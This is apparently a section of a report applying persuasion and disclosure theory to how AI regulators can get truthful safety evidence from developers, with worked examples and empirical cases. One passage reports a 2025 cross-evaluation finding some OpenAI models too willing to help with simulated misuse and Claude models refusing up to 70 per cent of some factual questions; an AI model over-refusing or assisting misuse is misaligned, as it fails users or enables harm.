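### Tests that cannot be coordinated

The rich-signals model lets a rival tailor its test to the developer's results. Two laboratories that work separately usually cannot do that, and their chance errors are independent given whether the AI model is safe. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the argument still holds with independent errors when the parties' interests are directly opposed.

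The proof starts from what each side can guarantee itself. The developer can always reveal everything and be approved with probability 0.4. The rival can also reveal everything, which secures a refusal with probability 0.6. These probabilities add up to 1, so in any equilibrium each side gets exactly its guaranteed share. The proof must then show that if one side leaves the regulator in doubt, the other can get more than that share.

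Suppose the rival runs a harsh test that fails every unsafe model and one safe model in four. Of a hundred models, thirty pass and are certainly safe. Only ten of the other seventy are safe, so the regulator would refuse them. The developer can respond with a separate test that passes every safe model and one unsafe model in 24. Of the seventy, this test passes the ten safe models and an average of 2.5 unsafe ones, which raises the posterior probability that a passing model is safe to 0.8, enough for approval. The regulator now approves 42.5 models on average, compared with the forty safe models it would approve if the rival revealed everything. The rival would have done better to reveal everything, so its harsh test cannot be part of an equilibrium.

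With only two possible truths, such as safe and unsafe, Ravindran and Cui find that every equilibrium is fully revealing unless the parties are indifferent between all outcomes. With more than two, full revelation in every equilibrium requires each pair of possibilities to meet a condition. When the regulator has ruled out everything except that pair, some party's payoff must not change in a straight line as the regulator's belief shifts from one possibility to the other. If a pair meets this condition, the regulator can tell the two possibilities apart in every equilibrium.

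A regulator with only a few possible decisions does not need the rivals to reveal everything. If it would refuse both dangerous and catastrophic models, the rivals may never reveal which of the two a model is, but they will reveal enough for the regulator to make the right decision. Ravindran and Cui also show that all equilibria are almost fully revealing when the rivals' interests are almost directly opposed. A version of the result holds even if each side has only one basic test, provided it can repeat that test as often as it likes. If the available tests are much more limited than that, competition can reduce the amount of information revealed.

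### When competition reduces what comes out

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that the general argument depends on whether the situation is "Blackwell-connected", meaning that each party, whatever the others do, can bring about by itself any more informative outcome that all the parties could produce together. If it is, rivals never reveal less than they would if they colluded to maximise their joint payoff, whatever their preferences. Otherwise, rivals with certain preferences will reveal less.

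Two drug companies illustrate the failure. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient, independently of the other. Half of all patients will buy whichever drug looks better. The other half will do so only if that drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal nothing or let every patient learn how well its drug would work for them. The table gives the percentage of patients who buy from each company.

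| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

If both companies reveal, they win over many of the cautious patients, and each sells to 34 per cent of patients instead of 25. But a company that reveals while its rival stays silent tells four patients in five that its drug won't work well for them, and those who would have bought a drug anyway buy the rival's. Each company therefore does better to reveal nothing, whatever the other does. If the two merged, they would reveal everything, so a competition authority that blocked the merger would leave patients worse informed.

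The outcome changes if each company can also publish evidence about the other's drug. Each would then gladly expose its rival, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention that drug companies occasionally advertise trials that show a competitor's side effects.

Letting both parties study the same question is not always enough. In another example, one food company sells genetically modified products and a second does not. Evidence about the safety of modified food helps the first company more than it hurts the second. If the first company can settle the question alone, it does. But if each company's research can only be so precise, the first researches up to its limit and the second does no research, although together they would have gained from a joint effort. An outside tester with limited access to an AI model may face a similar limit.

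In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) construct examples in which adding a sender reduces the information revealed. This can happen if senders cannot correlate their tests freely, if they reveal information one after another, or if they choose their tests at random. Each of these conditions violates an assumption of the rich-signals model. Randomising matters because a party that does not know what the others will reveal cannot add exactly the right amount to it.

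*Sequential Persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2019) gives an example of the problem with testers taking turns, which can be recast as a decision about release. A regulator refuses a model if its probability of being safe is below one third, allows a restricted release between one third and two thirds, and approves it fully above that. The probability is initially 0.8. The first tester likes a restricted release best and refusal least. If it were the only tester, it would run a test that lowers the probability to two thirds 60 per cent of the time, which is just low enough for a restricted release, and otherwise proves the model safe.

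Now add a second tester, which goes last. It likes full approval best and a restricted release least. Whenever the first tester brings about a restricted release, the second tests further, and the regulator then either approves fully or refuses. The first tester can no longer get the restricted release it wants and would only risk a refusal, so it reveals nothing. The regulator approves the model at the prior of 0.8. In this case the regulator loses evidence but no money, because at a probability of two thirds it was indifferent between full approval and a restricted release.

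If the same two parties test in the opposite order, their tests reveal everything. Li and Norman show more generally that adding a sender who goes first never makes the outcome less informative, but adding one who goes later sometimes does. In AI, the developer almost always tests first and outsiders follow. That order could matter when the regulator has intermediate options and the testers' interests are only partly opposed. It would not matter in the running example, where the developer knows that a hostile rival will test next and so can do no better than reveal everything.

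### Developers that test only their own models

Before a release, a developer's rivals usually cannot test its model. The developer has the model, its training records and its internal test results, and competitors may not see the model until the public does. The situation is therefore not Blackwell-connected, and the general theorem does not guarantee that competition helps. But a developer may still reveal more if approvals are scarce and it has to look safer than its rivals to win one.

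Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study this kind of contest, in which several similar senders each reveal information about their own proposal and the receiver chooses one. They find a single symmetric equilibrium, in which each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but reveals everything only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

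Suppose two developers each offer a government department an AI model with a 0.4 chance of being safe, and the department will buy the one that looks safer. Each developer runs a test after which the probability that its model is safe (its posterior) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.8. Against a rival using this test, a developer's chance of winning rises in proportion to its posterior, from 50 per cent at 0.4 to 100 per cent at 0.8. Since the posterior must average 0.4, no other test would give the developer a better chance of winning. The department ends up with a safe model 53 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent with no evidence and 64 per cent if the tests fully revealed whether each model was safe. Competition therefore delivers a little over half of the improvement that full revelation would bring.

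With more developers, each starts to prove beyond doubt that some of its safe models are safe. For the same prior of 0.4, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Developers in the contest | Chance that a developer proves a safe model safe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99% |

Full revelation may need infinitely many rivals in principle, but ten come very close to achieving it. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, though, and they aren't equally matched. *Competition in Information Disclosure*, which allows for two unequal senders, shows that a sender reveals more when its opponent is stronger. A clear leader with weak rivals therefore has less reason to run informative tests than those rivals do.

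A regulator that can refuse everyone is in a better position than the department, because it need not approve a model with a posterior below 0.8. Suppose it will approve at most one of two developers, and one of them tests truthfully. If the other also tests truthfully, it wins with probability 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.32, assuming the regulator picks at random between two safe models. If it runs the lenient test instead, its model reaches a posterior of 0.8 half the time but wins only when the rival's model turns out to be unsafe, so the probability of winning is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Truthful testing is therefore an equilibrium even though the regulator has not committed to a bar. This no longer holds when safe models are rare. At a prior of 0.1, the lenient test wins with probability 0.11 and the truthful one with 0.095. Teja and colleagues likewise find that, without a commitment, limiting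 approval to one developer does not always lead to truthful testing.

Developers have occasionally tested each other's models. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to allow the tests. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that its reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

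This was the nearest real case to the theory's rival testers, and it showed that competitors can produce evidence about each other that neither would necessarily have chosen to publish about itself. Otherwise, it was weak evidence for the theory. The models were already on the market, so no approval depended on the results, and both companies took part voluntarily. Neither had an obvious reason to test as hard as the rival in the theory, which keeps testing for as long as any doubt might help the developer. A regulator that wanted to rely on cross-testing would have to get a competitor access to the model before release, even though the competitor would gain if approval were refused. The developer would have good commercial reasons to object.

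### Two senders in the laboratory

Wu and Ye (2021), in another paper called *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the basic prediction with 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. In one version, a single sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the guess, the sender chose one of three detectors. The full detector always showed the true colour, the partial one showed red for every red ball and for one in five blue balls, and the third showed nothing. The partial detector should be the sender's best choice, since the receiver would guess red 44 per cent of the time with it, against 30 per cent with the full one.

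The other version added a second sender, who earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's detector and its result, then chose from a similar set in which the partial detector erred towards blue. If everyone played perfectly, a first sender who chose the partial detector would get a guess of red only 24 per cent of the time, because the second sender would contradict many of its red signals. The full detector would still give 30 per cent, so the first sender should reveal everything.

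Each student kept the same role for thirty paid rounds, with changing partners. Wu and Ye measured how informative the evidence was by how often a perfect reasoner would guess correctly from it. With no evidence, a perfect reasoner would guess correctly 70 per cent of the time.

| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses the evidence allowed | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Correct guesses receivers made | 86% | 93% |
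| First sender chose the full detector | 25% | 34% |
| First sender chose the partial detector | 66% | 48% |
| First sender chose no information | 9% | 17% |

Adding a second sender closed nearly two thirds of the gap between what one sender revealed and full information, but mostly not in the way the theory predicts. The first sender was supposed to switch to the full detector every time, but chose it in only 34 per cent of rounds, up from 25 per cent. That increase was not statistically reliable, except in the last ten rounds when Wu and Ye left out students who often chose to reveal nothing. They estimate that 73 per cent of the extra information came from the second sender's own evidence and 27 per cent from the first sender's change of behaviour.

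The first senders had little reason to change, because the full and partial detectors earned them about the same in practice. After a red signal from the partial detector, second senders made the best reply only 56 per cent of the time and offered no evidence 14 per cent of the time. When the two senders' signals conflicted, about a quarter of receivers sided with the first sender, although the evidence favoured the second. Each of these mistakes made the partial detector safer to run. Wu and Ye reproduced much of the pattern with a model in which people usually choose the better option but err more often when the options are close in value.

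Companies with expert staff and large sums at stake would probably calculate better than students who earned about twenty dollars. They would also have far more than three tests to choose from. A regulator would have to weigh much messier evidence than two coloured signals. If the regulator sometimes approved a model despite a rival's good evidence against it, developers would risk less by running a lenient test.

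## What commitment and competition do together

In the simplest case, a regulator gains nothing further by having both commitment and competition. It learns the truth from a single developer if it can commit to refusing every doubtful model, and it sometimes learns the truth from competing developers without committing to anything.

### Separate approvals

Suppose two developers have independent models, each safe with probability 0.4, and the regulator decides on each model separately. Under the certainty-only rule, the regulator's expected payoff is 0.4 from each model, or 0.8 in total. It would also get 0.8 if it knew the truth about both models, so no rule can do better, even one that ties a developer's approval to its rival's evidence. The regulator can therefore treat this as two one-developer problems, and the second developer puts no extra pressure on the first.

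Developers also compete for customers, but this rivalry does not by itself change how they test. Approval may be worth more to each developer when the regulator refuses the other. Suppose approval is worth 1 to a developer that has the market to itself and 0.6 to one that shares it, while refusal is worth 0. If the rival tests truthfully, it is refused with probability 0.6, so the expected value of approval is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. A developer's test of its own model can't change that figure, because it provides no evidence about the rival's model. The developer's payoff is therefore 0.84 times its chance of approval, and it picks whichever test makes approval most likely. That test is fully revealing under the certainty-only rule, and is the same lenient test as before under a case-by-case regulator.

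This holds as long as approval is never worse than refusal. Even if sharing the market were worth nothing, approval would still be worth 0.6 on average, and full revelation would remain the only best reply to the certainty-only rule. The rule also works when risks are correlated, provided that one model's safety never determines another's, because each developer must still supply the proof about its own model.

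### One slot and no promise

Competition can change testing when one approval rules out another. In Teja and colleagues' model, two developers, A and B, compete for a single slot. The regulator gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 1 from approving an unsafe one, so its case-by-case bar is 0.5, lower than in the running example. If it is certain that both models are safe, it picks A with probability *p*. Let *x* be the prior probability that both models are safe, *y* that only A's is, *z* that only B's is and *w* that neither is. Teja and colleagues prove that, without commitment, truthful testing is an equilibrium if and only if

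*px* ≥ *y* and (1 − *p*)*x* ≥ *z*.

To see why, suppose B tests truthfully. When B's model is safe, the regulator is certain of it, so A can win only if the regulator is also certain that A's model is safe. Truthful testing wins A the slot in these cases with a total probability of *px*. When B's model is unsafe, A is in the same position as a lone developer. With a bar of 0.5, a lenient test can win approval for as many unsafe models as safe ones, which adds at most *y* to A's chances. But the regulator can't be certain that a model is safe if some unsafe models get the same result, so A gives up the *px*. Leniency therefore helps A only if *y* is greater than *px*. If there are too few unsafe models to match the safe ones, A can leave just some of its safe models in doubt, and the gain and the loss shrink in proportion.

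In one of their examples, the four probabilities *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* are 0.49, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.21, and the regulator breaks ties with a fair coin. If both developers test truthfully, each has a 0.15 + 0.49/2 = 0.395 chance of approval. If one developer switches to a lenient test that passes every safe model and five in seven unsafe ones, it is approved only when the rival's model is unsafe, so its chance is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. No other test gives it a chance above 0.395.

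In the other example, all four probabilities are 0.25. A developer that tests truthfully now wins with probability 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375. If it reveals nothing, its posterior stays at 0.5 and it wins whenever its truthful rival's model is unsafe. That has probability 0.5, so truthful testing is not an equilibrium. Favouring one developer in ties doesn't help, since it weakens the other's reason to be truthful. Adding the two conditions together shows that the regulator needs *x* ≥ *y* + *z*, meaning it must be at least as likely that both models are safe as that exactly one is.

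In the example where developers test truthfully, they do so only because the safety of their models is correlated. Each model is safe with probability 0.64. If the models were independent, both would be safe with probability 0.41 and exactly one with probability 0.46, and truthful testing would fail. Because the models tend to be safe together, a developer with a safe model will probably face a safe rival, so it has to leave no doubt about its own. *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information* (2021) identifies two further effects when the qualities of the senders' proposals are positively correlated: the receiver tends to favour the sender that looked stronger at the outset, and good news about one sender's proposal is also news about its rival's.

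For independent projects, Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015), in *Limited Capacity in Project Selection*, solve the two-sender problem completely. Their receiver is an organisation deciding which of two proposals to fund, and the applicants produce the evidence. If it can afford only one, both applicants reveal everything when each proposal's prior is at least

2(1 − *b*)/(2 − *b*),

where *b* is the organisation's case-by-case bar. The required prior is two thirds at a bar of 0.5, one third at the running example's 0.8 and only 0.02 at 0.99. The more harmful a mistake would be, the higher the bar and the less a developer can gain from leniency. Except in borderline cases the equilibrium is also unique, so developers cannot settle on something less informative.

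Below the threshold, a slot helps the regulator much less. With two developers, a prior of 0.1 and the running example's payoffs, each developer's test shows its model to be unsafe 88 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves a posterior between 0.80 and 0.91. The regulator's payoff is 0.06, compared with 0.19 under full revelation. At a prior of 0.01, it gets only 3 per cent of the full-revelation payoff. For choices such as hiring, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) show in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* that a receiver picking one of several similar senders always gets at least a quarter of what it would get with full information. But they assume that no pick does harm, and they show that without this assumption the loss has no limit.

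Unequal developers are a further difficulty. Suppose the leader's model is safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.2. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's equilibrium, the rival reveals everything. The leader proves its model safe half the time and otherwise leaves the posterior at exactly 0.8, so the posterior is 0.8 whenever its model is unsafe. The regulator still approves the leader's model at 0.8 unless the rival proves its own model safe. The regulator's payoff is 0.6, compared with 0.92 if both developers had been truthful. *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2024) finds that with several unequal senders there may be no equilibrium, in which case the regulator has no prediction of how developers will test.

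### A rule for every prior

Commitment removes the dependence on the prior. Teja and colleagues' simplest committed rule sets the chance of each approval as follows:

P(approve A) = *p* × P(both safe) + P(only A safe)

P(approve B) = (1 − *p*) × P(both safe) + P(only B safe)

The probabilities on the right come from the regulator's posterior after it sees both tests. In effect, the regulator draws one of the four possible truths at random according to this posterior, then acts as if that truth were certain. When the tests reveal everything, the regulator approves a safe model if there is one and otherwise refuses both.

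The proof uses only the fact that posterior probabilities average to their priors. Given a test result, A's chance of approval is a weighted sum of two posteriors, whose priors are *x* and *y*. Averaged over all results, that chance is *px* + *y* whatever test A runs, so A cannot gain by switching from truthful testing to another test.

Teja and colleagues show that truthful testing remains an equilibrium for every prior even if the regulator gives developers a lower chance of approval than the formula specifies. The regulator must still never approve a model it knows to be unsafe, and must always approve a model it knows to be safe when it knows the rival's is unsafe. If it also always approves one of the models when it knows both are safe, truthful testing gives it the highest payoff that any rule could. With more than two developers, it can share the slot equally among the safe models.

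The linear rule itself is a poor choice because it gives developers no reason to prefer truthful testing to any other kind. A's chance of approval is *px* + *y* whatever test it runs, so every combination of tests is an equilibrium, including one where both developers reveal nothing. If tests cost anything, revealing nothing is strictly better for them.

That equilibrium would be worse for the regulator than having no rule. In the running example, with two independent models and a fair coin for ties, the linear rule would approve each developer with probability 0.4²/2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.32, even if neither had produced any evidence. Approving a model at the prior of 0.4 gives the regulator an average payoff of −2, so its expected payoff would be 0.64 × −2 = −1.28. It would get 0 by refusing both models and 0.64 if both developers were truthful.

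### Rules that permit silence

A harsher rule can fail for a different reason. Suppose the regulator refuses everyone whenever anyone's evidence leaves it in doubt. If A is truthful, B does best by being truthful too, because the regulator will refuse B if it has any doubt about B's model. But if A reveals nothing, the regulator will refuse both developers whatever B does, so B may as well reveal nothing too. Both revealing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, in which neither is ever approved. This could not happen with one developer, which would always gain by proving its safe models safe, so adding a competitor makes the committed rule less reliable here.

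Both developers would prefer the truthful equilibrium, so they might well reach it. But the regulator can avoid the problem without relying on this by applying the certainty-only rule to each model separately, because it then refuses a developer only when that developer's own evidence leaves doubt.

The same remedy works for a single slot. The regulator gives the slot to a developer that proves its model safe, tosses a coin if both do, and refuses any model still in doubt. A developer that proves its model safe therefore has at least a one-half chance of getting the slot, and one that doesn't has no chance. Each developer does best by choosing a test that fully reveals whether its model is safe, because only such a test proves every safe model safe.

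Gao and Luo's punitive rule covers only the case in which exactly one developer is vague. Other equilibria may exist, depending on how the regulator responds when several developers are vague at once, so a published rule should cover that case too.

Developers might also agree on what to reveal, and they would gain from doing so when there is one slot and the regulator decides case by case. In the running example, truthful testing gives each of two developers a 0.32 chance of approval. If both agreed to run the lenient test, at least one would pass with probability 0.75, so each would have a 0.375 chance of approval and the regulator's payoff would be 0. The agreement is fragile, since a developer that secretly ran a slightly stricter test would win almost half the time. But companies that compete release after release might learn to keep to it. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result that competing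 senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones does not apply, because developers that test only their own models are not Blackwell-connected.

If the regulator approves only models it knows to be safe, developers gain nothing by colluding. Together they can't win more approvals than there are safe models, and truthful testing already wins every approval the rule allows. This is true even if one developer can pay another to stay silent.

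### When a weaker promise is enough

Boleslavsky and Cotton write that limited capacity can "substitute for commitment power". The table compares the regulator's total payoff under limited capacity and under commitment, for two independent models with the same prior and the running example's payoffs.

| Approvals | Bar | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.4 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.8 (case by case) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
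| Separate | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| Separate | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| One slot | 0.8 (case by case) | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| One slot | 0.95 or 1 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

A regulator that can insist on certainty that a model is safe does best with separate approvals at every prior. With the slot, it would learn nothing more and couldn't approve a second safe model. A regulator that can't commit at all is usually better off with the slot, as Boleslavsky and Cotton found, unless both models already look very likely to be safe. With equal priors and these payoffs, the slot stops being the better choice at a prior of about 0.9.

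Combining commitment with competition is most useful to a regulator that can make only a limited promise. Suppose it can credibly commit to a bar of 0.95, but not to refusing a model at a posterior of 0.99. With separate approvals, each developer aims for exactly 0.95, and at a prior of 0.1 the regulator gets 0.16. With one approval slot, both developers reveal everything and the regulator gets 0.19, which neither the slot nor the promise would have achieved alone.

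Under a bar of *b* and a prior of *q*, a developer facing a truthful rival can win with probability *q*(1 − *q*/2) by telling the truth. A test that aims for exactly *b* succeeds with probability *q*/*b* but wins the slot only if the rival's model is unsafe, so its overall chance is (*q*/*b*)(1 − *q*). Truthful testing is at least as good if

*b* ≥ (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*/2).

At a prior of 0.1, this bar is about 0.95, whereas a lone developer reveals everything only if the bar is 1. More rivals lower the bar further, because a model not proven safe wins only if every rival's model is unsafe. With three developers, a bar of 0.90 is enough for truthful testing, and with five, a bar just over 0.80 is enough. With six, the case-by-case bar of 0.8 is enough, so the regulator doesn't need to promise anything.

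Having several developers can strengthen a promise, but only if they compete for a limited number of approvals and the promise is less than certain. Rivals may also make the promise easier to keep, since a regulator that refuses one model may have another to approve.

### When winning or losing affects developers differently

Developers may not all want approval equally, and some may care about who else gets it. Gao and Luo study both complications for a receiver that can commit. In their grant example, a government agency announces how it will award one grant before researchers run pilot studies of their own projects. Refusal is not always the worst outcome for a researcher, because winning a grant for a hopeless project might leave her with months of wasted work. Gao and Luo prove that the agency can still get truthful evidence while choosing the award that maximises any weighted total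 of the researchers' payoffs, provided that the benefit of winning rises with the quality of the project.

For example, suppose the grant is worth 3 to a researcher with a promising project, −1 to one with a poor project, and losing is worth 0 to both. A researcher is hardest to punish when the agency thinks there is a one in four chance that her project is promising. Winning and losing are then both worth 0 to her on average, so no award can leave her worse off than that. If promising projects win with probability *h* and poor ones with probability *l*, revealing the truth about the same mixture of projects is worth

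¼ × 3*h* − ¾ × *l* = ¾(*h* − *l*).

This is never negative if promising projects win at least as often as poor ones, so she has no reason to be vague. An AI regulator could use the same argument if developers gained more from releasing safe models than unsafe ones, perhaps because they would have to pay for any harm. A rule that approves safe models more often than unsafe ones would then meet the condition.

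In Gao and Luo's other example, the winner can harm the losers, as when sports teams bid for a star player who will then play against the teams that missed out. The receiver wants to choose the winner that gives the senders the highest total payoff. If one sender is vague, the receiver can leave it out and choose the winner that is best for the others.

Exclusion is never better for the excluded sender than telling the truth. If truthful testing would have made it the winner, exclusion makes it worse off. If a rival would have won anyway, that rival was the best choice for everyone together. Exclusion switches to the choice that is best for the others, which cannot lower their total. If the excluded sender also gained, the overall total would rise, which is impossible because it was already as high as it could be.

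The example shows the value of excluding only the vague developer, even though a regulator mainly concerned with public safety would not choose winners to maximise developers' payoffs. Suppose a weak developer's model has a 0.05 chance of being safe, and the developer loses 0.2 whenever its stronger rival is approved. If the regulator decides on each developer separately and the rival's model is safe with probability 0.4, truthful testing gives the weak developer 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.03. If the regulator refused everyone when anyone was vague, the weak developer could get 0 by revealing nothing and blocking its rival. If the regulator refused only the weak developer, revealing nothing would give it −0.08, so it would do better to test truthfully.

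### Whether AI approvals are scarce

A regulator can approve every safe AI model, so permission to release one is not naturally scarce. The regulator could create scarcity by approving only one model in each period, but it would lose more by doing so as the number of developers grew. With a prior of 0.4 and truthful tests, its payoffs would be as follows.

| Developers | Separate approvals | One slot | Lost to the slot |
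|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 3.01 |

With ten developers, four models would be safe on average, and the regulator would turn away three of them. In the table, every safe model has the same value. If a second safe model did much the same work as the first, the loss from turning it away would be smaller, but customers would still lose the benefit of competition between the two.

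A single slot also reduces each developer's reward for testing. Under a rule that approves only proven-safe models, a lone developer wins approval with probability 0.40, each of five with probability 0.18 and each of ten with probability 0.10. If a decisive test cost 0.15 of the value of approval, a lone developer would run it, but ten rivals would not all do so. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik and two co-authors, 2026) finds a related problem when disclosure is costly. Each sender becomes less willing to disclose as more are added, and the decision-maker can end up worse off even if the senders have opposing interests.

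The rules may also affect how safe developers make their models. In a model of project funding, Boleslavsky and Carlin find that more informative evaluations or more available funding tend to reduce investment in project quality. The running example suggests one possible reason for the effect of evaluations. Raising the chance that a model is safe from 0.4 to 0.5 raises its chance of approval by 0.125 under the lenient test but by only 0.1 under truthful testing, so the developer gains less from the same safety work. A regulator would have to weigh this weaker incentive against the benefit of keeping unsafe models off the market through truthful testing.

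AI developers sometimes compete for a limited number of places when governments give out money or contracts. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, describes a South Korean project that began with five teams in 2025. In August 2026 the science ministry cut the number of teams from four to three. The teams were competing for public support, mainly computing power worth about 40 billion won per team, not for permission to release a model.

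The team that lost, Motif Technologies, had the highest score on one international benchmark, 47 against 37 for the next best. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked to see the detailed scores. First and last place were only 4 points apart out of 40 on benchmarks, 2.4 out of 35 in the expert review and 5 out of 25 in the user review, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). A regulator that approved each model separately would only have to decide whether it met the standard. When places are limited, the regulator must also rank models that are nearly equal, and may reject a developer whose model met the standard.

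The contest provides little evidence that scarcity improves developers' own safety testing. Developers competed on performance and usefulness, and the ministry and outside evaluators chose how to measure both.

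## The case for tests the regulator chooses or runs

A safety regulator could take charge of the measurement, as South Korea's science ministry did in its contest. It could prescribe the tests, assign the testers, or test models itself in a public institute. If it can do any of these well, it could remove the problem directly by taking the choice of test away from the developer, and relying on committed rules and competition between developers would seem roundabout.

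### Why control of the test can replace a threat

A lone developer gains from persuasion because it decides how many unsafe models pass. If the regulator sets that share instead, it can read the test result and make whichever decision then looks best. With a perfect test, the regulator gets the full 0.4 per model and never has to refuse a model it would like to approve, so it doesn't need to commit to an approval rule in advance.

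The test need not be perfect. Of a thousand models in the running example, 400 are safe. Suppose the regulator's own test passes 95 per cent of safe models and 1 per cent of unsafe ones. Then 380 safe models and 6 unsafe ones pass, the posterior after a pass is 0.98, and the regulator gains 380 − 24 = 356, or about 0.36 per model. If the test passes a share *s* of safe models and a share *u* of unsafe ones, acting on the result is worth

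0.4*s* − 2.4*u*

per model. This is positive as long as unsafe models pass less than one-sixth as often as safe ones. One-sixth is also the ratio a lone developer would choose, which is why its test is worth nothing to the regulator.

The developer can still submit evidence, but it cannot take away what the regulator has learned. The developer's best option is to retest the 614 models that failed, using a test that passes the 20 safe ones and 5 of the unsafe ones. The regulator approves those 25 at a posterior of 0.8, breaks even on them and keeps its total payoff of 356. Since more information never hurts a regulator that decides case by case, the developer's evidence cannot reduce the regulator's payoff below 0.36 per model.

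All this assumes that the reported result is genuine. A developer could run a prescribed test carelessly or misreport its result, and a tester that hopes for more work from the developer might do the same. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. The rules fixed the pollutants and the format of the report, so a plant had little scope to choose a lenient test. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what would happen if plants didn't hire and pay their own auditors.

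Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random, 233 plants, for a new system that covered the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
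- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. They reported paying their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants, but the results were not used to judge the auditors.

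Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell. A lone developer in the persuasion model also aims for a result that is just good enough, but it runs an honest test, whereas these auditors were making figures up.

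Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, about four-fifths. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). The same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

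Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10 per cent when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. So even a regulator that controls the testing has to consider how companies expect it to use the results.

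Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor that nobody checks could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the checks. An assigned auditor is unlikely to take measurements that cost more than the fee. They tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

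The experiment shows that prescribing a test is not enough if the company under test picks and pays the tester. A committed rule might not have helped much either, since the regulator's best rule in Gao and Luo's theoretical model of pollution audits draws out no information. The experiment provides little evidence about persuasion through the design of tests, because the tests were much the same under both systems.

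### What could carry over to AI evaluators

Central payment seems the easiest part to copy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not choose the replacement. The paper cites credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, because a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

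Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a pooled fund, but would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. That seems safer, because companies that ran the fund together might all prefer lenient evaluators. Elizabeth Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has not accepted payment from leading AI developers for running evaluations, which is another way to avoid the problem.

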